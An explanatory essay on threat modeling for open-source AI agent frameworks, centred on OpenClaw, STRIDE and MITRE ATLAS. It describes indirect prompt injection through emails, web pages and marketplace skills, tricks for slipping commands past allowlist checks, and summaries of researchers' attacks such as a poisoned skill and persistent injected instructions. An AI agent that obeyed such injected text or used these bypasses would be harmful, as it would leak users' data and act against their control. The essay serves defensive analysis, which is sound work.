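# Community threat modeling for open-source AI agent frameworks

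## What a threat model of an open agent project is for

A threat model is a structured account of what a system protects, from whom, how someone could attack it and what defenses it has. Software teams have written threat models for more than two decades, mostly for programs whose own code determines what they do. An agent framework instead connects a language model to tools, memory and communication channels, so text from the model can run a command, open a file or send a message. Anyone who influences what the model reads can therefore influence what the computer does. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, describe the model's output in such a framework as "itself a control signal".

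Some open-source agent framework projects maintain and publish a threat registry, which lists each threat with an ID, a rating and the defenses against it. Maintainers can use the registry to decide what to work on, and users can use it to judge the risks of using the framework. Both uses depend on keeping the registry up to date with the attacks that people actually carry out. An outdated registry may do harm, because a long table with a defense beside every threat looks reassuring even if nobody has checked it recently.

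### One task and its weak points

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. In the post announcing version 2.0, the project suggests a simple first job: watch a parent's inbox for emails from school, and send a Telegram message when something important arrives. If an email links to a web page with a permission form, the job could have two more steps, in which the agent fetches the page and then runs a command to download the form into a folder on the parent's computer.

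An attacker could enter at each step. Anyone who knows the parent's address can send an email containing an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. The model receives the parent's request and the email together as text and can't reliably tell which one it should obey. Whoever controls the web page can plant instructions there in the same way, and the parent may never look at the page. When the agent runs commands, it can carry out the attacker's instructions on a machine that holds the family's files and passwords.

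An attacker can also get in less noticeably through a skill, a downloadable extension made of instructions and sometimes code. If the agent uses a skill the attacker wrote to handle email, the harmful instructions were there before the first email came.

None of this requires much technical skill. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the project's page on whom its software trusts, describes the typical failure as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

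### Threats, vulnerabilities and incidents

Security writing uses several words that sound interchangeable and are not. The school email helps to separate them.

A **threat** is a way someone could attack the system, whether or not anyone knows of a specific flaw. "A web page carries hidden instructions and the agent obeys them" is a threat to this parent even if all the framework's code works as intended.

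A **vulnerability** is a specific flaw in code or configuration that an attacker could use. For example, a framework may inspect the text of each command and run only those on an approved list. Suwansathit and colleagues describe how attackers got around OpenClaw's version of this check by, among other tricks, breaking a command across two lines. A programmer can repair that flaw, and the project then publishes an **advisory**, a notice of the vulnerability that usually gives its severity and the version containing the fix.

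An **incident** is an attack or failure that happened outside a test. The parent's messages really did go to a stranger.

A **mitigation** is a control meant to make a threat less likely or less harmful. For example, OpenClaw wraps fetched pages and emails in specially generated tags, with a security notice, to mark them as outside material for the model. It can also ask the user before it runs a command. **Residual risk** is the risk that remains with those controls in place. The model may still follow instructions inside the tags, and a distracted user may approve a command without reading it.

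Threats, vulnerabilities and incidents do not always occur together. Fixing the command check removes one vulnerability, but the threat of a poisoned web page remains. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an incident, and an incident can happen without a vulnerability. If the parent has allowed the agent to run commands without asking, and a malicious page causes it to run one, the software has done what its settings permit. OpenClaw's maintainers close reports of this sort without action unless the injected text also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch). Such cases therefore don't appear in the advisories. The list of threats includes them but doesn't show whether they have ever harmed anyone.

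A mitigation also has to be switched on, and OpenClaw's documents conflict on whether command approval is on by default. On the trust page that launched its security program, OpenClaw states that by default the software denies any command missing from the approved list and asks the user. According to the *Security trust model*, the default for a single trusted operator is to run commands on the host machine with no approval prompt, which the project calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself." The parent's residual risk differs greatly between the two cases.

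### OpenClaw, the main case

Peter Steinberger, a developer working in Vienna, began OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages to a model. It was soon called Clawd, or Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's lawyers objected, Steinberger wrote in the blog post announcing the name OpenClaw, and the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026. It became OpenClaw on 30 January according to the project's history page, or on 29 January according to Suwansathit and colleagues.

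By then the code had over 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users star projects they like to bookmark them. In mid-February Fortune (2026) reported that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. The foundation is now a registered American non-profit with paid staff, although its founding announcement on the OpenClaw blog says Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." By 26 August 2026 the repository had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 commits, or recorded changes, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

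The parent's request passes through most of the software's parts. It arrives through a *channel*, an adapter for one messaging service such as Telegram, which checks the sender against a list of permitted people. The channel passes the message to the *gateway*. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes this as one long-running process per host machine that holds all the messaging connections and that every other part connects to. The gateway authenticates those connections and routes messages between them.

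Next, the *agent runtime* assembles the model's input, including earlier conversation and the instructions of any installed skills, and sends it to a model provider. When the model calls a tool, the runtime either handles the call itself, as with fetching a page, or passes it through the gateway to a *node*, a process on the user's machine that can run commands there. Each of these hand-offs may be a trust boundary, a point where data or control passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees. The project's registry marks five such boundaries.

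The site Agent Skills documents an open format in which a skill is a folder containing an instruction file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts. OpenClaw users can download skills from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. Suwansathit and colleagues note that the runtime treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions, which gives a stranger's text roughly the same authority as the owner's. A threat model therefore has to cover ClawHub, even though most of what it distributes comes from people outside the project.

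OpenClaw is a good main case because so much of its security record is public that readers can compare its threat model with other evidence, which few agent projects allow. Its threat registry, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, lists 22 threats and is still labeled version "1.0-draft". Readers can compare it with the project's rules on which reports it accepts, the 535 advisories published by the end of April 2026, and analyses by outsiders with no stake in the registry's reputation.

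It is not a typical project, though. Red Hat and Tencent supply maintainers, and OpenAI and the University of Michigan are major donors. It also has more people attacking it and reporting on it than a small framework would. If its registry falls behind, a project with two maintainers and no money will probably struggle too, but success at keeping up would be weaker evidence that the small project could do the same.

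Registries of this kind often use three shared frameworks. STRIDE, from Microsoft, is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit research organization MITRE, is a catalog of attacks on AI systems, arranged by the attacker's goal at each stage and the methods for reaching it. The OWASP agentic lists, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, name the main risks of software in which a model can take actions.

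### What open source changes

Attackers can study the code for flaws and the registry for flaws the maintainers already admit. OpenClaw's trust page defends publication on the ground that the techniques are already public in papers, blogs and conference talks, while users lack a clear account of the risks they run. That is plainly right for prompt injection in general. It is a weaker defense of the registry's more specific admissions, such as the statement that no sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's own privileges. But a competent attacker could learn that from the code in an afternoon and most users could not, so on balance publishing it seems to help defenders more than attackers.

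Openness also brings in people who help fix security problems. In the OpenClaw blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger credits openness for the speed of the project's security work and names companies that run the software in production and now help secure it. The post is a founder's defense of the project and does not compare it with a closed product.

The people doing the work are often volunteers. Steinberger writes of the maintainers that "most have day jobs." The foundation's announcement named six engineers on its staff, but version 2.0 had 933 contributors, 569 of them first-time contributors. Anyone can propose a change to the threat model or the code, but nobody outside the paid staff has to revise an entry when the code it describes changes. A volunteer registry may therefore be detailed only in the areas that interested someone.

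The volume of contributions makes this harder. In GitHub's interview, the maintainer Josh Lehman recalls contributors with several hundred pull requests (proposed changes) each, produced by automated systems that searched the project for issues. Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, describes people copying other contributors' pull requests to collect the badges that maintainers had used as a sign of trust. If a project invites the public to help write its threat model, the same few reviewers have to separate the useful proposals from submissions like these.

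The project also does not control deployment. A company that hosts its own software can decide who logs in and which settings apply, but OpenClaw's maintainers publish code that other people run on laptops, on rented servers and inside other products. NVIDIA distributes it with its own security layer, and Microsoft has built an agent product on it. The threat model therefore has to assume a particular use, which for OpenClaw is one operator, or a team whose members trust one another, for each gateway. Anyone who can message an agent with tools can use those tools through it. Putting such an agent in a public chat room therefore breaks the model's assumptions, and the people who do so may not have read them.

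Steinberger's dispute with the research paper *Agents of Chaos* concerns this point. By Steinberger's account, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026 and found serious failures, but they had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad command access and used no sandbox. That is a reasonable complaint about headlines, but it matters less for a threat model, since any user can choose the same settings. One of those settings, running commands on the host without asking, is the ordinary single-user default according to the *Security trust model*.

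The maintainers told GitHub that users complained when they tightened the default restrictions on the agent's workspace, but that looser defaults risked security incidents. When users can switch off a protection or move to a rival framework, a project cannot record a threat as handled just because it has made the safest setting the default.

### Earlier practice

Open-source projects were writing threat models before AI agents appeared. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. It paid outside security firms to audit Kubernetes and published the results in 2019, including a threat model of the main components. The CNCF's security group also reviews other CNCF projects, starting from a self-assessment that each project's maintainers write. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the consortium that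 develops web standards, also advises authors to consider threats from the beginning of a specification. OpenClaw announced its open threat model when it already had a large following.

The closest thing to a general rule is the *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), a set of graded requirements from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). At Level 2, which covers projects with at least two maintainers and a small number of regular users, a project that has made a release must assess its most likely and most damaging security problems. It must carry out threat modeling and analyze its attack surface, the parts of the system open to attack, only at Level 3, which covers projects with many regular users. OpenSSF describes threat modeling as an exercise in which the project "thinks like a hacker", brainstorms how someone could break the system, and lists each threat so that it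 can plan a defense.

The requirement obliges a project to perform threat modeling but not to publish the result, so OpenClaw's public registry goes further than the rule. OpenSSF's guidance is to update the work "for new features or breaking changes". But attacks on agents can change even when the software doesn't, because a newly phrased prompt injection can exploit existing features. A project could therefore follow the guidance and still have a list that misses recent attacks.

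## Drawing the system and finding threats with STRIDE

Most threat modeling methods begin with a drawing of the system, because it makes attacks easier to brainstorm. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) outlines the process as four questions taken from Adam Shostack, who headed threat modeling at Microsoft. A team asks what it is building, what can go wrong, what to do about that, and whether it did the job well enough. The drawing answers the first question, and STRIDE helps answer the second.

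### The diagram

The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people and outside services, processes are running code, data stores are files and databases, and data flows are movements of information between the other three. The analyst lists the components, draws an arrow wherever data moves, and marks the trust boundaries that the arrows cross.

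The analyst also writes down whom the system trusts and which protections already exist, because these assumptions determine which threats count. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had students analyze a system and assume its connections were unencrypted, which ruled out every threat that relied on breaking encryption.

In the school email example, the parent, the school, the web page and the model provider are external entities. The gateway, the agent runtime and the node on the parent's computer are processes. Saved conversations and the folder of installed skills are data stores.

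OpenClaw marks five trust boundaries in its threat model:

- Channel access lies between the chat services and the gateway. The gateway checks each sender against an allowlist and asks connecting devices for a token, a password or a private-network login.
- Session isolation keeps conversations apart. The software labels each one by agent, channel and correspondent.
- Tool execution separates the agent from the machine it acts on, through a sandbox or through approval of commands.
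- External content covers fetched pages, emails and automated notifications, which the software wraps in tags before the model reads them.
- The supply chain boundary surrounds ClawHub, where publishers need a GitHub account at least 14 days old and scanners inspect each skill.

The project also lists six data flows. They match the boundaries fairly closely.

| Flow | Route | What it carries | Listed protection | Boundary crossed |
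|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Channel to gateway | User messages | Encryption in transit, allowlist | Channel access |
| F2 | Gateway to agent | Routed messages | Session isolation | Session isolation |
| F3 | Agent to tools | Tool calls | Policy enforcement | Tool execution |
| F4 | Agent to outside sites | Requests for web pages | Blocking of requests to internal addresses | External content |
| F5 | ClawHub to agent | Skill code | Moderation, scanning | Supply chain |
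| F6 | Agent to channel | Replies | Output filtering | Channel access |

The list omits several important flows. F4 covers the request for a web page but not the text that comes back, which is what carries a hidden instruction. OpenClaw's external content boundary exists to deal with this danger, but someone working through the list of flows would not examine the returning text. No flow goes to the model provider, and none ends in a data store, yet Suwansathit and colleagues count the provider and the memory system among OpenClaw's seven main components. A missing flow can do more harm than a missing threat, because the analyst never considers any of the threats along it.

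Other people draw the same software differently. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three boundaries dominate OpenClaw's runtime: where user input enters the agent core, where the core passes work to tools and skills, and where the agent makes network connections. They were preparing to search the source code for flaws, so they had less reason to draw the marketplace.

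There is no agreed rule for placing boundaries. Tuma (2021), in *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, reports that student teams were unsure where to put them but were more likely to be right about threats to flows that crossed one. Volunteers will probably find a definition less useful than the three questions Zhang and colleagues asked at each boundary: what attacker-controlled data crosses here, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two?

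A boundary may also be weaker in the software than it looks on the diagram. Zhang and colleagues point out that every stage of the runtime has the full privileges of the user who started it, so nothing inside the runtime contains a fault in one part. OpenClaw's diagram shows a sandbox as the default at the tool boundary, but an ordinary single-user installation runs commands on the host by default. An analyst should draw the installation people have, which for the parent may mean no barrier between the agent and the family's files.

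### Six categories on two flows

With the diagram done, the analyst goes through it looking for six kinds of threat. There are two common ways to do this.

In STRIDE per element, the analyst takes each element in turn and checks a chart for the categories that apply. In the version that Scandariato and colleagues used, external entities are open to spoofing and repudiation, data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes are open to all six categories. For F1, that means two checks on the sender, three on the flow and six on the gateway.

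In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst instead examines two elements and the flow between them as one unit, such as "a Telegram user sends a message to the gateway". The chart lists threats to consider for each kind of pair. In Tuma's example, an external entity passes input to a process, and the chart lists spoofing and repudiation. The analyst returns to the gateway for each element it communicates with, and so considers a stranger posing as the parent separately from a program posing as the parent's computer.

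Taken together with the parts at either end, F1 and F3 each yield a threat in all six categories.

| Category | F1: chat message to gateway | F3: agent's call to a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as another user or program | A stranger changes their display name to match a permitted contact, and the gateway accepts their messages. | A rogue program connects as the parent's node, receives the agent's commands and returns false results. |
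| Tampering: changing data or code without permission | Someone alters a message on its way from the chat service, so "save the form" becomes "send the form". | A file name copied from a web page contains a second command, which runs along with the download. |
| Repudiation: being able to deny an action | A permitted sender has the agent delete a folder and then denies it, and the log shows only a display name. | A command deletes files, and no record shows whether the parent, a web page or a skill prompted it. |
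| Information disclosure: revealing private data | Someone with access to the chat company's servers reads the parent's messages. | A command contains a password, and the software writes it to a log in plain text. |
| Denial of service: making the system unavailable | Someone floods a shared chat, and the parent's messages there wait in the same queue. | A web page gets the agent to start downloads until the disk is full. |
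| Elevation of privilege: gaining access beyond one's rights | Someone allowed only to chat gets the gateway to treat a message as an administrator's command. | A command that is not on the approved list runs because the checker misreads it. |

Some of these threats match reported vulnerabilities. Suwansathit and colleagues assign 119 of the 470 advisories they studied to the channel interface. The recurring cause, also listed in the spoofing row, is that the software identified people by details they could change on the chat platform. Another 77 advisories concern the check on commands. Besides splitting a command across two lines, attackers could use BusyBox, a single program that contains many others, so checking only its name doesn't show what will run. They could also shorten an option's name, which many command-line programs accept, to get past a filter that matches only the full name.

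Comparing the rows with the listed defenses shows where the flows are weakly protected. On F1, encryption addresses tampering and eavesdropping along the connection, and the allowlist addresses spoofing if the identities it relies on are sound. Neither addresses denial of service, and a per-sender message limit is still only a recommendation in OpenClaw's registry. They also can't settle disputes about who sent what. The software logs conversations, but a log is poor evidence if it identifies people by names they can change.

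OpenClaw assumes that the users of one gateway trust one another, and whether the elevation threat on F1 counts depends on that assumption. If they do, a permitted sender who runs a command gains no extra privileges, and the project's scope policy excludes reports based on distrust between users. The threat model therefore needs to state the assumption beside the threat, where readers who have set up the software differently will see it.

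OpenClaw's maintainers drew the diagram and then sorted the threats in their registry by ATLAS's attack stages instead of using STRIDE. None of those stages corresponds to repudiation, which seems a real gap for software that acts in its owner's name.

STRIDE produces many possible threats even for small systems. In the main part of the study by Scandariato and colleagues, diagrams averaging about 14 elements gave an average of 214 possible threats. Analysts cope by *reduction*, examining one of several similar elements and applying the result to the rest. This is risky for OpenClaw's 15 chat adapters. Suwansathit and colleagues found that each adapter implements its own sender checks, so a clean result for Telegram is weak evidence that the Slack adapter is safe.

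### One sentence in several categories

The hidden instruction in the school email, to forward messages to a stranger, is harder to place because it fits four STRIDE categories. It is spoofing because the email's author gives the agent orders as if they were the parent, and tampering because the text changes what the agent is trying to do. It is also elevation of privilege because someone with no account on the computer directs its tools. Once the agent forwards the messages, it is information disclosure too.

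The overlap is untidy, but a more serious problem is that a poisoned web page can pass every check on the incoming flow. It can arrive over an encrypted connection from the genuine site, exactly as its author wrote it, so there is no spoofing or tampering to detect. The attack happens when the model reads the page, but a standard data-flow diagram shows the model as an ordinary process and has no symbol for a component that may take instructions from its data.

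Suwansathit and colleagues had the same difficulty with a different framework. They adapted the stages of a conventional network intrusion to OpenClaw and had to add one, *context manipulation*, in which the attacker corrupts the information the model relies on without running any code. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) uses a plausible but hypothetical attack on OpenClaw to reach a similar conclusion about defenses. Permission prompts and execution controls do not settle whether the model should trust a workspace file it has read. The file may also still be there when a scheduled task next starts the agent.

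One reply is that STRIDE's categories are there to help people think of threats, so it doesn't matter if a threat fits several. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, gives a single risk as many of the six letters as apply. I think this is mostly right for a registry, since recording a threat under a debatable heading is far better than not recording it. But the label can mislead people about the remedy. The natural fix for spoofing is a stronger login, which does nothing about a sentence in an email that the parent asked the agent to read.

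Several groups have modified STRIDE. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. The school email clearly belongs in this category, and having the category makes analysts less likely to overlook such attacks. But it covers most of what is distinctive about an agent, so analysts need to subdivide it before it helps much in finding particular threats.

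ASTRIDE also automates the work. Three image-reading models examine a system diagram, and a language model merges their findings. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 synthetic records. They call the results accurate, but offer only training curves and example outputs as evidence. They don't report how many of the threats ASTRIDE found were correct or how many it missed, and they acknowledge signs of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely.

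*STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six categories but redefines them. Tampering now includes contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to bypass its restrictions. The analyst also tags "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the diagram. These tags address the missing symbol by marking where a safeguard depends on how a model happens to respond. The new definitions are better suited to a company that trains models than to a framework like OpenClaw, whose maintainers don't control the training data of the models it calls.

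Zhang and colleagues adapted STRIDE to find flaws in code. They split tampering into untrusted text entering the model's prompt and untrusted data steering a tool, because the two involve different components and bugs. They did not treat repudiation as a separate concern, and they left out general denial of service because it shows up only when the software runs. They wrote rules for two source-code scanners based on the resulting five categories, then tested them on 217 OpenClaw advisories they collected after finishing the rules. The share of flaws detected rose from 21.7 to 66.8 percent with one scanner and from 13.8 to 75.1 percent with the other.

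That is the best evidence that STRIDE can lead to something useful on an agent framework, though STRIDE deserves only part of the credit. Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules by studying 229 earlier advisories, so the test is better evidence that OpenClaw's flaws recur than that STRIDE would have predicted them. On live code, the rules also raised many false alarms, which people had to sort through.

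Methods adapted for AI looked weaker in a trial on a working system. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three of them, though not ASTRIDE or *STRIDE-AI*, to a small company's software that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the threats found with OWASP's ten main risks for language model applications. The methods found different threats and gave limited help with identifying risks from the supply chain and human behavior. For OpenClaw, such risks would include a malicious skill and a tired parent who approves a command without reading it.

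### How much people find

Researchers have measured how well people, mostly students, find threats with ordinary STRIDE. They measure *precision*, the share of reported threats that are correct, and *recall*, the share of existing threats that the team found.

Scandariato and colleagues studied 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analyzed an online newspaper system with no security controls, and two experts marked the results. In the third year, four teams analyzed a version with logins and access rules, and drew much larger diagrams.

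In an experiment included in Tuma's thesis, Tuma and Scandariato compared the two ways of going through the diagram. They divided 110 master's students into 27 teams, which analyzed a home monitoring system in a four-hour session. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with 45 students, mostly in pairs, but did not measure recall (*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, 2022).

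| Study | Teams | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.8 per person |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 4 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.5 per person |
| Tuma, per element | 14 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 4.35 per team |
| Tuma, per interaction | 13 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 3.27 per team |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 12 | 0.40 | Not measured | 2.5 per team |
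| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | 10 | 0.43 | Not measured | 3.57 per team |

Scandariato and colleagues counted the hours of every team member, while the later studies timed the team as a whole, so the reported speeds differ more than the actual ones. Adjusted for team size, most of the results come to roughly one or two correct threats per person-hour, not including the time to write them up properly. The only significant overall difference between the two variants was that the per-element teams had better recall in the larger experiment. Shostack himself describes the per-interaction version as hard to use without a reference chart, so a volunteer can reasonably start with the per-element version, which is simpler.

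The recall figures matter most for a public registry. On average, these teams missed about 40 to 70 percent of the threats they could have found. Results also varied widely between teams. In the first two years of the newspaper study, one team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more, and the students did not seem to realize how much they had missed. A volunteer who finishes a STRIDE analysis may therefore trust the resulting list more than they should.

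Even those figures may be too high. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed only if it applied to the system and appeared in STRIDE's published catalog of examples, so missing an attack of a kind not in the catalog would not have lowered anyone's score. Recall could be lower for real attacks on agents, because new kinds keep appearing.

Volunteers may do better than these students, who were mostly new to the method. Someone who has spent months on OpenClaw's gateway knows where its weak points are, and a community can pool its findings. If three people each found 36 percent of the threats and their omissions were unrelated, together they would find about 74 percent. Real omissions are probably related, though, since teams in both home monitoring experiments reported fewer repudiation and elevation of privilege threats than other kinds. Pooling also adds up the mistakes, and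 at a precision of 0.4 a maintainer would reject three entries for every two worth keeping.

Volunteers with only an evening might do better to start with what an attacker would most want. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared ordinary STRIDE with a risk-first version in two industrial case studies. People found threats at the same rate with both versions, but found twice as many high-priority ones with the risk-first version. The parent would therefore start from the passwords and private messages and work back to the flows that can reach them.

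### Giving the work to a language model

A language model can help a short-staffed project by going through its diagram for threats. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, with Microsoft's STRIDE tool. They used two applications deliberately built with a total of 70 flaws. At its best, ThreMoLIA named threats covering 65 of them, while Microsoft's tool covered 39. Ten of the 70 flaws were in an AI customer support feature, and ThreMoLIA's best runs found all ten while Microsoft's tool found none.

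The comparison is somewhat biased toward ThreMoLIA. Its best score on the larger application, 58 of 63 flaws, came from merging two sets of results. Given only the data-flow diagram, it covered 46. It could also use ATLAS and OWASP's lists of AI risks, which volunteers can read too, so some of its advantage on the AI flaws may come from better reference material.

Models have done less well in tests of putting threats into the right STRIDE category. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on threats to 5G phone networks, and the best accuracy was 72 percent. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) gave six 5G threats to eight small open models and found that extra training on security or telecoms text did not reliably help. Both studies used models well behind the current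 ones, and sorting threats into STRIDE's overlapping categories matters less than finding them.

A model could help most with finding threats, because people miss so many of them. But Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives. They treated any remaining threat that fitted the framework as valid, even when the application had no matching flaw. A maintainer can't ignore false positives, because someone has to check each plausible entry against the code.

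## Finding threats with MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS lists attacks that criminals have carried out on AI systems or that researchers have shown to work. Volunteers can go down the list and ask whether each attack could happen to their framework, whereas with STRIDE they get six broad categories and have to think of the attacks themselves. MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

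OpenClaw's registry follows ATLAS's attack stages. How much this helps depends on how well ATLAS covers attacks on agents and on whether the maintainers matched their threats to the right entries.

### Tactics, techniques and evidence

A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as Initial Access or Exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and some techniques have more specific versions called sub-techniques. Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051, or T0051 for short. Its sub-technique T0051.001 is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions reach the model through a web page or another outside source. Tactic numbers begin with TA, as in TA0010 for Exfiltration.

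MITRE (2026) publishes the catalog as a data file. The July 2026 release contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. Fourteen of the tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

Each technique has a maturity label for the strength of the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a page of release notes, defines three:

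- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a mock attack or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Techniques also have platform labels for the systems they apply to: Predictive AI (such as an image classifier), Generative AI, Agentic AI, or Enterprise for ordinary company systems. In the July data, 27 techniques and sub-techniques have only the Agentic AI label. Of these, 8 are Realized, 16 Demonstrated and 3 Feasible, so the agent-only entries mostly describe what researchers have managed to do. Criminals may have used some of the other 19 too, since MITRE can only rate techniques on the cases it knows about. For example, MITRE rated the destruction of data through an agent's tools as Demonstrated in February 2026, but as Realized by July.

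A volunteer who read only those 27 entries would miss prompt injection, which also applies to chatbots. They would also miss Malicious Link and Escape to Host (breaking out of a sandbox), which MITRE connected to OpenClaw but labels Enterprise.

The catalog also contains mitigations and case studies. A case study describes one attack as a series of steps and links each step to a technique, so a volunteer can consider what would stop each one. Steps also make the hidden instruction in the school email easier to classify than it was with STRIDE, where it fitted four categories at once. The attacker gets the text into the inbox (Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, T0093). The model reads it and follows the instruction (indirect prompt injection, T0051.001). The agent then emails the parent's messages to a stranger (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, T0086).

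### A catalog that changes every month

ATLAS had little about agents before its September 2025 release, which added 15 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE developed the agent entries with Zenity, an agent security company. Zenity counts 14 of them as the first in ATLAS to focus on agents. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, stealing credentials stored in that configuration, and sending data out through the agent's tools. MITRE also renamed an older technique from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

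MITRE added more in most of the next ten months. In March 2026 it added entries for malicious agent tools in the supply chain, for wasting an agent's budget on needless tool calls, and for taking over a computer through an agent that runs on it. In July it split tool poisoning into three sub-techniques, based on whether the attacker corrupts a tool's description, its code or the answers it returns. That month it also added an entry on publishing poisoned tools, with OpenClaw's marketplace as an example of where attackers do this.

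The number of ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques rose from 112 in September 2025 to 178 in July 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now issues a release every month. Frequent releases improve coverage, but they also make work for any project that refers to ATLAS. MITRE also retires and merges entries, so a reference can stop working even if the registry that contains it hasn't changed.

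### Who decides what goes in

Much of the recent work came from Secure AI, a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, whose members are mostly companies. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with helping to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The 16 contributors they thank include Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Verizon Business, but no open-source projects.

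The catalog's advice sometimes suits such companies better than it suits volunteers. ATLAS's first mitigation, Limit Public Release of Information, is to restrict what outsiders can learn about an organization's AI software, which OpenClaw can't do while remaining open source.

People outside the center can still send MITRE corrections to techniques and mitigations, or submit a case study through the ATLAS website. The September 2025 release included a case study from a user. Cunningham and Dotter mention new submission workflows but don't say what MITRE requires a case study to show. MITRE evidently doesn't require actual harm, because it has published case studies of researchers' demonstrations.

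MITRE (2024) designed a separate system for sharing incidents in STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging information about attacks, and compared its own role to running CVE, the public list of numbered vulnerabilities. Anyone can submit an incident, but unlike CVE entries, the anonymized reports go only to what MITRE calls a community of trusted contributors. A volunteer outside that community can therefore report an attack on an agent but can't check a registry against the other reports, which may be the best evidence about real attacks.

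### MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw

In a short report of 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) applied ATLAS to OpenClaw. The team took cases reported by security researchers, matched each step to a technique, and drew an attack graph, a diagram of the paths from one technique to the next. They then looked for techniques that recurred across the paths. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these "chokepoint techniques" because blocking one could interrupt several attacks.

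The investigation covered four cases from ten days:

- **AML.CS0048, 25 January.** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The researcher could read credentials from the configuration file and, by chatting with the agent, gain full administrator rights inside its container.
- **AML.CS0049, 26 January.** Researchers put a skill with a hidden malicious prompt on OpenClaw's marketplace. They exploited flaws in the marketplace's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour.
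- **AML.CS0050, 1 February.** A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer, through the vulnerability CVE-2026-25253.
- **AML.CS0051, 3 February.** Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page whose hidden instructions made the agent run a script. The script added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts, so that an attacker could keep sending it commands from a remote server.

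The recurring techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. This list is useful for deciding where to look, and MITRE produced it within a week of the last case. It is weaker evidence of which attacks are most likely, because all four cases came from researchers, who have reason to prefer new and striking attacks to routine ones that work. Only the first case clearly involved other people's live installations.

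MITRE reports discovering seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but doesn't name them. Dates in the ATLAS data suggest that six are the entries from 30 January: Poisoned AI Agent Tool, Malicious Link, Escape to Host, Exploitation for Credential Access, Exploitation for Defense Evasion, and AI Agent (using the victim's own agent to relay an attacker's commands). The seventh may have been T0104, a number no longer in use that comes just before the numbers of most of these entries. If so, it has probably become part of the July entry on publishing poisoned tools.

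If these are the right six techniques, "unique" is too strong, because four have counterparts in ATT&CK and attackers were sending people malicious links long before OpenClaw. The six were new to ATLAS, which added them because of OpenClaw.

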